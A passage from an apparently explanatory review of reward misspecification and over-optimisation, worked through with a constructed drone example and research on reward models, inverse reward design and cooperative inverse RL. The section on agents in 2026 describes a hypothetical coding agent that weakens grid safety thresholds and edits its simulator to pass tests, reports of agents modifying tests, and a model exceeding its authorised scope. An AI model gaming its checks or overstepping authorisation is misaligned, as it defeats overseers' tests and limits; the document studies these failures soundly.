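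A policy that stays close to a reference policy can't do much worse than the reference. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is K, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in their average values to

(best value − worst value) × √(K/2)

In the first column, moving from k = 0 to k = 1 gives a divergence of 0.02, which allows a loss of at most 3.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the drone loses almost exactly that. Maximising gives a divergence of 0.69, which allows a loss of up to 2.0. However, the inequality only limits the loss relative to the drone's starting point, and a drone that picks routes at random already loses 1.7 per flight compared with always flying short.

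### Small average errors on rare behaviour

A reward model can also score all the common options correctly and still cause a large loss. Suppose it correctly scores the short route at 4.0 and the long route at 0.6, but scores flying through a gorge at 5 when its true value is −10. If one record in 1,000 involves the gorge, the average error over the records is only 0.015. A drone that flew through the gorge at the same rate would lose an average of 0.014 per flight compared with taking the short route on those occasions. A drone that maximises the score flies through the gorge every time and loses 14 per flight.

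Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved the general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For any fixed average error, however low, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can achieve that error and still produce a policy with large regret. But for a given data distribution, a low enough error does guarantee low regret. In a task with a single choice, suppose every option makes up at least a share m of the data and the average error is ε. The errors on any two options then add up to at most ε/m, so the regret of maximising the learned reward, compared with the best available option, is also at most ε/m. When the gorge appears in one record in 1,000, this bound is 15. If every route made up at least a tenth of the data, the same average error would give a bound of 0.15.

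Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from a reference policy. Suppose the drone's reference policy takes the short route on 40% of flights, the gorge on 0.1% and the long route on the rest. If the penalty strength τ is 1, the trained drone enters the gorge on 0.6% of flights and earns 3.75. If τ is 0.1, it enters the gorge on 98% of flights. The penalty strength needed for safety depends on how wrong the score is, which the developer doesn't know.

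These guarantees assume that the training labels reflect the true reward. Better coverage of the gorge would correct the model's score for it, but no amount of coverage would correct the preference for the long route, because the raters' votes favour that route.

### Goodhart's law and early stopping

Researchers often call the specified objective a *proxy*. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which optimising the proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it.

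Their geometric explanation represents each policy by its occupancy, meaning how often it takes each action in each state. The possible occupancies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in it. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, and the policy starts inside the solid, the true reward rises at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can then move only along it. The true reward falls if the part of the proxy's direction that lies along the face points away from the true reward, which may happen.

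With three routes, the solid is a triangle with one route at each corner. A policy that starts in the middle and moves in the direction of the fitted reward reaches an edge when the drone stops using the power-line route. There the drone takes the short route 47% of the time and the long route 53%, for a true reward of 2.19. The policy then moves along the edge to the long route's corner, where the true reward is only 0.6. The fitted and true rewards are only about 20 degrees apart, so a small angle between them doesn't prevent a large loss.

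Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping training before the true reward starts to fall. The developer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the true and proxy rewards. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy reward vector. In the triangle, the drone gains 2.63 of proxy reward per unit on the way to the edge and 0.29 along it. A bound of 20 degrees gives a threshold of 0.90, so the drone stops at the edge and keeps its 2.19 of true reward.

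This rule is pessimistic because it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall. If the long route were really worth 4.0 and the short one 0.6, the fitted ranking would be correct, and stopping at the edge would leave the drone with 2.41 instead of 4.0.

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids, cliffs and trees, where a system optimised a proxy for the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the system optimised the proxy. Each proxy was a blend of the true reward and a second random one, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens with rewards that people design. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world.

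Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point optimisation becomes harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on it. The stopping rule's guarantee fails if the true angle exceeds θ, which partly supports their argument. Experts who can judge the true reward directly could help estimate θ, but the drone's records can't, because they are equally likely whether the fitted reward ranks the two routes incorrectly (World A) or correctly (World B).

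### Measuring over-optimisation in language models

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and optimised language models against the proxies. The gold reward rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. The fall was smaller with larger proxy models and more training data.

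For policies trained by reinforcement learning, their formula for the gold reward is

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the experiment (this β is unrelated to raters' rationality). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The formula reaches zero at exp(α/β), which is 2.7 times as far in d, or 7.4 times the divergence. A developer who overshoots the peak by this much loses the whole gain.

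Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same formula fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods. In place of a gold reward, they used GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fit about as well as the formula, so the data don't single out this exact form.

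More recent work asks how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a divergence budget K is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of rewards across possible responses, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

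They tested how the best gold reward reached depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and values of M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, a curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. With either curve, returns diminish quickly. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

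These experiments measure how well a proxy learns the gold reward, but they can't detect errors caused by context that the gold reward omits. In the drone example, a gold reward that counted the raters' votes would show no over-optimisation, even as the true value fell to 0.6.

### When the objective leaves out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider objectives that omit attributes of the world. In their model, a state has L attributes, each with a lower bound, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy objective includes fewer than L attributes and increases with each one it includes.

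By their first theorem, if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lower bound. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted attribute a little further, use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes, and score higher. For example, a drone rewarded only for photographs would use its entire battery reserve to take more of them.

This outcome isn't necessarily bad overall, since the extra photographs might be worth the lost reserve. The second theorem gives a condition under which it becomes arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of states that the resources allow and that people value at or above that level is *compact*. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse than that level. If and only if this condition holds, optimising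 any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility below any chosen level, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds when, among other things, people care less and less about further increases in any attribute they already have plenty of.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* questions two of the premises. The first is that the lower bound on each attribute is very low. In his example, people value the sum of two attributes, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is x alone, so optimisation ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. That outcome is worth about 4.25, which is worse than a starting point of (3, 3), worth 6, but better than one of (2, 2), worth 4. If y could fall to −10, the system would finish at about −5.7 from either start. The catastrophe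 therefore depends on how low the attributes can fall, which the theorem assumes rather than proves.

The second premise is compactness, which fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can be for people. Neth considers such limits reasonable and proposes a different condition. Some omitted attribute must currently be above its minimum, and any possible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than the present. Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually makes people worse off than they are now, though not arbitrarily worse off. This weaker conclusion is easier to believe of a real system, but it still concerns the long run and doesn't indicate how soon the decline begins.

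Omitting the mission from the drone's reward differs from omitting an attribute, because the drone can't trade the mission for more of something else. The two problems can combine when context determines which attributes matter. Flying quietly might be worthless over a quarry but important over a hospital. A reward fitted mostly to quarry flights would put almost no weight on quietness, and a drone optimising that reward would sacrifice quietness everywhere, including over hospitals.

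### The argument for catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe objective must contain. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. A highly capable agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximises a proxy fixed in advance.

Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or what people want does nothing useful but also little harm, like a robot that falls over and stays there. An agent that knows its environment but maximises an arbitrary reward does far worse, because it competently rearranges the world to suit that reward. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold T between the two baselines.

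Their main theorem says that to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/q) × D(T ‖ v)

bits of information about the true reward. The value v is slightly above what the agent with the arbitrary reward achieves. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities T and v. The *attainability* q is the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring that outcome about. When q is small, pointing to one good outcome isn't enough, because it will probably be impossible, and the proxy has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly.

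Suppose T is 0.5 and v is 0.01, so that D is 2.3 bits. If q is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Each answer to a comparison supplies at most one bit, so comparisons alone would have to number in the billions. If q is one in a million, a few million comparisons might be enough. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger totals, since describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, but nobody has measured these quantities for a real system. A reward model built on a language model also draws on the language model's training text, which contains information about what people want and counts towards the total.

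The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that a blackout is bad in one town would not help predict whether a blackout is bad in the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to known groups of outcomes, where outcomes in the same group have the same reward and rewards are independent between groups. They argue that q could remain tiny for groups too, but that seems doubtful for broad ones. If "the power grid keeps running as it does today" were one such group, a capable agent could almost always bring it about, so q would be close to 1 and the bound would be only a few bits.

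The theorem also assumes that what people want is statistically independent of what the environment makes possible, and that nobody corrects the proxy once the agent starts learning about its environment. Moderate optimisation can still be safe. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, for any positive amount of information there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure that do better than the uninformed agent. The proof shows that a safe level exists, but a developer would still have to find it.

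The paper also notes that developers usually stop training early and deploy systems with fixed parameters, which don't explicitly optimise an objective during use. It is an open question whether such systems behave as if they did. The paper makes a good case that extremely capable agents shouldn't pursue a fixed objective without limit, but its claim to cover any objective from current industrial development is harder to accept.

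### What imitation avoids and what it gives up

Imitation learning scores actions directly, so training does not push the clone to search for extreme ways to obtain an outcome. In familiar situations, it does roughly what people did. In World A, where maximising the fitted reward works badly, the cloned drone earns 1.96 and a drone that maximises that reward earns 0.6. In World B, where maximising it works well, the clone earns 3.76 and the other drone earns 6.0.

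The clone still copies the pilots' mistakes and their average behaviour, which nobody would have chosen for any single mission. If the mission were recorded but the pilots chose the wrong route on 27% of surveys, a drone that copied them on each mission would earn 4.44, while one that maximised a reward fitted separately to each mission would earn the full 4.6. If a new route worth 12 on every mission opened, the clone would never take it, because no pilot had flown it.

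Marklund and colleagues make the same point about more ambitious tasks. People who want a machine to cure a disease can't demonstrate how to do it, but they can reward the result. Optimisation is valuable because it can find unfamiliar solutions, but finding them takes the system into situations where its reward is least reliable.

### Agents and authorisation in 2026

Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and passed simulation tests, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests. They compare this to recent reports of agents that modify software tests to raise their benchmark scores. Whether editing a test is acceptable depends on context. A programmer may ask an agent to update an outdated test, or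 to fix the code without touching the tests, but a reward based on the number of passed tests is the same for both requests.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Authorisation depends on context, since the same login or file deletion can be right for one job and forbidden in another. If a training reward counted only completed tasks, strong optimisation could favour ignoring such limits whenever they got in the way.

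The public record doesn't show that this happened. It shows what the model did in tests and what OpenAI decided, but not which training objective produced the behaviour. The reward might have penalised unauthorised actions correctly in training, but the model might not have generalised this to new tasks. The model might also have misread its permissions, or the instructions might not have made them clear. As with the drone that took the wrong route on a daytime rescue, scoring the unauthorised runs with the original training reward would help show whether the reward was wrong.

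## What information closes the gap, and what does it cost?

In the constructed drone example, a drone that knows the mission before each flight earns 4.6. Knowing the mission is therefore worth 0.6 to an operator whose drone always flies short, the best context-blind policy, and 4.0 to one whose drone always flies long. These values are the regrets of the two policies.

The second operator could get 3.4 of that 4.0 by switching to the short route, without any mission reports. After the switch, mission reports are worth buying only if they cost less than 0.6 per flight.

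### How accurate does a mission detector need to be?

Mission reports can be wrong. Suppose a detector works out the mission from radio traffic and is right with probability q, whichever mission it is. A drone that follows the detector earns

0.4 × 10 × q + 0.6 × 1 × q = 4.6q

This is more than 4.0 only if q exceeds 4.0/4.6, or about 0.87. Following a detector that is right 85% of the time would lower the drone's value to 3.91.

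The threshold is high because the stakes are unequal. A drone that would otherwise fly short changes its behaviour only when the detector reports a survey. Flying long then gains 1 if the report is right and loses 10 if the mission is really a rescue. Averaged over all flights, following the reports pays if

0.6 × q × 1 > 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10

which gives the same 0.87. If a rescue were worth only 1, like a survey, the threshold would be 0.6.

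For the operator whose drone always takes the long route, following the detector looks worthwhile at any q above 0.13. Even a coin toss would raise the value from 0.6 to 2.3, because it would send the drone by the short route on half the rescues. Researchers who compare a context-aware system with a poor context-blind one can therefore attribute a large gain to a detector that carries no information.

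Overall accuracy can mislead too:

| Detector | Right on rescues | Right on surveys | Overall accuracy | Value if followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always short) | 100% | 0% | 40% | 4.00 |
| Equally good on both | 90% | 90% | 90% | 4.14 |
| Better on surveys | 80% | 99% | 91% | 3.79 |
| Better on rescues | 99% | 50% | 70% | 4.26 |

The drone performs worse with the most accurate detector in the table than with no detector. The detector that yields the highest reward misclassifies half of all surveys but almost never misses a rescue.

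### Giving the context to the reward model

If the data include the mission, a developer can make it an input to the reward model. Pitis and colleagues split the error of such a model into two parts. Let Δ be the true difference in utility between two answers and Δ̂ the model's estimate. If the true context is c and the model guesses ĉ, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term is the error the model would make if given the right context. The second is how much its judgement changes between the right context and the guessed one. If the first term is small, the remaining problem is to identify the context.

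The bound treats all errors in Δ alike. Suppose a drone's model has learned both missions perfectly but sometimes confuses them. When it mistakes a rescue for a survey, it estimates the short route's advantage as −1 instead of 10, an error of 11. When it mistakes a survey for a rescue, the error is also 11. But the drone loses 10 from the first mistake and only 1 from the second, so a developer who uses the bound to decide where to focus effort also needs to know how much is lost through each mistake.

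Pitis and colleagues tested whether reward models use the context they are given. In their dataset, the preferred response reverses with the context, so a model without the context scores about 50%. The context is either a short criterion ("uses a formal tone") or a longer scenario describing who is asking and why. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 examples, partly from this dataset. They also tested it on Multifaceted Bench, which other researchers built and in which the context is a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message).

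| Model, given the context | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model before fine-tuning | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The fine-tuned model has an advantage in the first two columns because it trained on examples from the same source. Those tests are also easy, because the researchers wanted cases where the context left little doubt about the answer. The gain of about 11 points on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that the skill transfers.

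The gain nearly vanished on ordinary data without recorded contexts. The researchers took 1,000 human judgements from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and had GPT-4 write a plausible context for each from the prompt and the two answers. These contexts raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%, presumably because they contained no new information about the person. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but a context written that way can reveal that choice.

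A modest number of judgements from the same person can supply that information. In another test, GPT-4 Turbo played five invented users, and the researchers inferred each user's profile from some of that user's choices. The fine-tuned model predicted 52.8% of choices with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from 2 choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. So 32 comparisons per user provided about 85% of the gain from having the true profile. Real users may need more comparisons, since they are less consistent than a language model following a written profile.

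### When the stated context is ignored or false

The models in these 2024 experiments sometimes ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to prefer bad answers, which should have reversed the usual judgements. On the Chatbot Arena data, the original 7B model still matched the usual judgements 65% of the time, the fine-tuned one 52%, and the best model, Llama 3 Instruct (70B), 35%.

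However, a model that is highly sensitive to the stated context will follow it even when it is false. Someone who isn't a doctor can claim to be one, and a customer in a hurry can call a survey a rescue. In the drone example, if customers mislabel a fraction f of surveys as rescues, the drone loses 0.6f per flight, and at worst it does no better than if it always flew short. If they mislabel a fraction f of rescues as surveys, it loses 4f, and once f exceeds 15% it would do better to ignore the labels. An operator with limited time should therefore check the survey labels first, unless false rescue labels are several times as common.

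### Teaching a robot what the context changes

Recording the context doesn't help much if every context needs its own large set of comparisons. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons needed by learning the effect of context separately from the task. Their robot starts with features of the state that a person can interpret, such as its distance from the stove, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each feature, a small neural network takes the feature and the whole state and outputs a *calibrated feature*. All distances should receive about the same value when the stove is off, but short distances should receive much lower values than long ones when it is hot.

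To train the network, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it better respects that feature. The person can also answer that the two are equal, which teaches the robot that distance from a cold stove is irrelevant. Ordinary comparisons then determine how much weight each calibrated feature gets in a particular task. The robot can reuse the calibrated features when the task changes.

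The researchers tested the method with simulated users on three tasks in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. When context affected one feature, each method received 100 queries before learning new tasks from ordinary comparisons. With 5 to 10 of these comparisons, calibrated features gave rewards up to 15% more accurate than the best alternative. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features, even though each method first received 300 queries. The tenfold reduction in preference queries applies to learning a new task, so it helps most when someone will teach the robot many tasks.

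In one study, 12 people each answered 100 queries about each of two features, in a session of 70 to 90 minutes. They rated the calibrated features above the uncalibrated ones even when training used only 25 answers, and the ratings levelled off after 50. Six participants wanted roughly the same relationship between a utensil's sharpness and its distance from a person, and the other six described five variations on it. One person's answers are therefore a useful starting point for another person's robot, but they don't fully replace that person's own answers. The participants judged the learned relationships on a screen, so the study doesn't establish that they would have been happier with the robot's behaviour.

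In the simulations, the method sometimes failed to learn that a feature doesn't matter in certain contexts, because randomly chosen queries can miss important parts of the state space. It also needs someone to supply the interpretable features.

These queries can compare situations from different contexts, whereas the drone's raters only compared routes for the same mission. Their answers were the same in World A, where a rescue is worth 10 and a survey 1, and World B, where those values are swapped, so the answers could not distinguish the two worlds, however many they gave. If the raters were instead asked whether it is worse to fly a long route on a rescue or a short route on a survey, those in World A would say the rescue and those in World B would say the survey, so a single answer would be enough to distinguish the worlds.

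### Systems that can change their own context

A reward that depends on context can give a system a reason to change the context. The drone, for example, would gain by arranging more emergencies. A designer could try to remove that incentive by subtracting the best reward available on each mission from the reward for every route. The right route then scores 0 on both missions, while the wrong one scores −10 on a rescue and −1 on a survey. The best route on each mission stays the same, and a drone that never makes mistakes gains nothing from extra rescues.

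But a drone that takes the wrong route on 10% of flights now averages −1.0 on rescues and −0.1 on surveys, so it gains by avoiding rescues. The designer could instead subtract the drone's own current average reward on each kind of mission, and update that figure as the drone improves. This removes the incentive to prefer one kind of mission, but not the incentive to pick the easiest flights within each kind.

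The system might also influence the evidence about the context without changing the context itself. In *Dreaming to Assist*, DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that shares control of a racing car with a simulated driver. It infers whether the driver wants to overtake or stay behind, and its reward depends partly on the inferred objective. Because the assistant also steers, it affects the movements from which it infers the driver's intent. A penalty on the size of its interventions reduces this influence but does not remove it.

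### Reading a written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward usually works in the situations its designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat such a reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, without considering lava. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive into lava, because the value the reward gives to lava is not a reliable guide to what the engineer wants.

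The inference rests on the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them. If V is the average true value of the behaviour that a written reward produces in the test setting, then

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β V)

where β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule combines this with a prior over true rewards to give the probability of each true reward:

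P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The constant implicit in the first formula is hard to compute because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a shortcut in which the robot follows the written reward in the test setting, treats the resulting behaviour as β human demonstrations, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

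Suppose the drone's designer tests only on surveys and writes a reward that favours the long route, and that three true rewards were equally likely beforehand: the long route is better on every mission, the short route is better on every mission, or the better route depends on the mission as in the original table. The designer could have written a reward favouring either route, the right route on a survey is worth 1, and β is 5. The probability of the designer writing this reward is then 99.3% if the long route is better on surveys and 0.7% if it isn't. Given this reward, "always long" and "depends on the mission" each have a probability of 49.8%, and "always short" has 0.3%. The drone can fly surveys with confidence, but it is still uncertain which route is better on rescues.

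The researchers tested the idea in a simulated grid called Lavaland, where the test worlds contained lava and the designer's world did not. In one variant, two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, so some squares registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. A robot that followed the reward literally went to those squares, while one that used inverse reward design went to a target that registered as such on both sensors. In two harder variants, the robot had no lava detector, only raw sensor readings that differed between terrains. The researchers combined the method with risk-averse planning, and report that it avoided lava and did substantially better than following the reward literally.

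With this approach, the designer only has to say where the reward was tested. However, the agent is cautious about everything unfamiliar, including improvements. A risk-averse drone might reject a new route worth 12 on every mission because the designer never tested it.

The new context also has to be visible to the drone. If the launch pad, weather and instructions look the same on a rescue as on a survey, the drone will treat the rescue as another survey and fly long with high confidence. A poor prior has the same effect. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lets the true reward lie outside the set of rewards the designer could have written, but it needs a workable prior over true rewards. If that prior gives no probability to rewards that depend on the mission, the drone will never be uncertain about what to do on a rescue.

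*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to a designer who writes a separate reward for each environment. An algorithm treats all of these rewards as observations of one true reward. The paper reports less work for designers and better performance. The drone's designer could write one reward for surveys and another for rescues, but unless the algorithm is also given the mission each reward was written for, the two rewards contradict each other about the same two routes.

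### When is a question worth its cost?

A system that knows it is uncertain about what a human wants can ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a game between a human and a robot. Chance determines the initial state of the world and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Only the human sees θ. The two then act, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The human therefore benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, although the game does not reward either activity directly.

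The parameter θ stays fixed throughout the game, like the context in a contextual Markov decision process, so it can represent the drone's mission. The researchers prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember the whole history.

In their example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so a paperclip is worth slightly more than a staple. A human who considers only the value of their own two items makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely infers from this that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8.

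The human could instead make one of each, which is worth 1.00. If both understand this choice to mean "I care about them almost equally", the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning misses this gain because it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them.

Solving such games initially took a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that takes exponentially less and doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational. The method made larger games solvable, and in these the human taught and the robot achieved more by interpreting the human's actions as teaching. In practice, people have to know the convention, and someone who doesn't realise that making one paperclip and one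 staple sends a message will probably make two paperclips.

In these games a question is simply another action with a cost, so the usual rule for the value of information applies: ask if the answer is expected to improve the decision by more than the question costs. Let p be the drone's probability that its mission is a rescue. If the answer is always right, it is worth

10p + (1 − p) − max(10p, 1 − p) = min(10p, 1 − p)

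At p = 0.4 this is 0.6, as before. If a question costs 0.5, the drone should ask when p is between 0.05 and 0.5. The answer is worth most, about 0.91, at p = 1/11, where the two routes have equal expected value. At p = 0.5, where the drone is most uncertain about the mission, the answer is worth only 0.5. A drone that asks whenever the mission is unclear would therefore ask some questions at the wrong times.

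The loss from asking can also depend on the mission. If waiting for a reply reduces the value of a rescue by 2 but doesn't affect the value of a survey, the average loss at p = 0.4 is 0.8, which is more than the answer is worth.

Some answers also stay useful longer than others. Suppose the drone assigns equal probability to Worlds A and B. Without more information, its best option is to always fly long, which is worth 3.3 per flight on average. Learning the stakes raises this to 5.0, and learning the mission raises it to 5.5, since the right route for each mission is the same in both worlds. But the operator has to report the mission before every flight, while one answer about the stakes applies to all of them. Over 100 flights, that one answer adds 170. Once the stakes are known, a mission report adds only 0.5 per flight on average, so it is worth having only if it costs less than that.

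### Objectives stated in words

People can also say what they want. "Fly short on rescues and long on surveys" closes the drone's whole gap if the drone understands it and knows which mission it is on. Developers give language models such instructions in system prompts, and the results on Multifaceted Bench show that stating the context can considerably improve a reward model's predictions. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also publish behaviour specifications, which describe how their models should behave and what takes priority when considerations conflict.

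Training can use such documents directly. Zhou and colleagues discuss constitutional AI, which applies written principles, and deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety specifications before answering. They argue that written principles still need interpretation, because what counts as "helpful" or "safe" behaviour depends on the circumstances. A model's stated reasoning may also differ from what determined its answer, so they recommend checking its behaviour as well.

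Their own proposal, contextual multi-objective optimisation, adds a *router* that uses the situation to determine which objectives matter, which constraints apply, who is affected, how certain the system needs to be, and when it should ask for confirmation or involve a person. The system then discards every action that violates an active constraint and picks the best remaining one, which may be to ask a question or refuse. A helpful answer therefore can't compensate for a privacy violation, as it could if the system added up one weighted score.

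Zhou and colleagues support this with a short proof. Suppose each of two actions keeps the same scores for helpfulness, safety and so on across two contexts, but a constraint that applies in only one of them reverses which action is right. No fixed weighting of those scores can then choose correctly in both contexts, though they acknowledge that a score that included the context could.

The router introduces its own errors. If it classifies a high-risk request as low-risk, the system doesn't apply the necessary constraints, and if it classifies a harmless request as high-risk, the system refuses it. Zhou and colleagues warn that a router may work on familiar categories but fail on new tasks, ambiguous requests or deliberate attempts to fool it. They suggest testing it with pairs of similar requests that call for different behaviour, such as a request to summarise the user's own document and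 a request to summarise one that contains someone else's private data.

This is a proposal without experiments, so nobody yet knows whether such a router would be accurate enough. A router is a kind of detector, so the drone calculation applies to it too. If the stakes are as unequal as those of a rescue and a survey, a router that is right 85% of the time does worse than treating every case as high-risk. Separate error rates for high-risk and low-risk requests would be more useful than a single accuracy figure.

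A more basic objection is that no list of contexts can be complete. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't say what the parties should do in every circumstance. Practically all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and writing it all down would cost too much. Specifications for machines have the same problem. Suppose 1% of the drone's flights carry urgent cargo past a crowded festival, where the short route is worth −100 and the long route 0. The dispatcher's form has only two boxes, so the dispatcher records these flights as rescues. The drone then takes the short route, and the loss averages 1.0 per flight over all flights.

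The objection is correct, but it is a reason to plan for the gaps rather than to give up on lists. A third box on the form, marked "other", could send the drone the long way until someone decides. In this example, that box would be worth more than the distinction between rescues and surveys. Courts and customs fill the gaps in human contracts, and a language model's knowledge of what people usually expect might fill some of the gaps in a list. A cautious default also has a drawback, since a dispatcher who ticks "other" on every unusual rescue will lose most of the value of those flights.

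### From stated objectives to reward terms

Words still have to become numbers if a system is to train on a reward function. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, set out a procedure for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning. It has three steps:

1. List the objectives of the task and keep asking why each one matters until the answers are fundamental. "Avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". Then find something measurable for each, such as the length of the trip in seconds.
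2. Draw a diagram of which measurements cause which others, and choose the cheapest set that covers them all. A measurement is covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered.
3. Find the weights by asking a person to choose between invented outcomes. Each answer rules out part of the range of possible weights.

An existing algorithm solves the second step exactly. In the third step, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of reward terms, and only logarithmically with the precision required. These are mathematical guarantees, and the paper reports no experiments. The guarantee for the third step requires reliable answers, because one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true weights.

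The first step can still produce a poor proxy. Shi and Knox suggest measuring "minimise collisions" by peak acceleration or jerk, but braking hard to avoid a crash also produces a high peak. They recommend using several proxies when one is easy to game.

Missing context can cause an error in the second step. Whether a drone finds a survivor depends on both its route and its mission. If the designer leaves the mission out of the diagram, the route appears to be the only cause of the outcome. The method may then drop the outcome and reward the route itself, producing the context-blind reward that the designer was trying to avoid.

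The third step suits the drone well because an invented choice can compare outcomes from different missions. Since 40% of flights are rescues and 60% are surveys, a drone that can't see its mission should fly short if a rescue is worth more than 1.5 times as much as a survey. The operator can ask the people responsible whether they would rather lose two rescues or three surveys. If they would rather lose the surveys, the drone should always fly short. This earns 4.0 of the possible 4.6, and the operator doesn't need to know that a rescue is actually worth 10 times as much as a survey.
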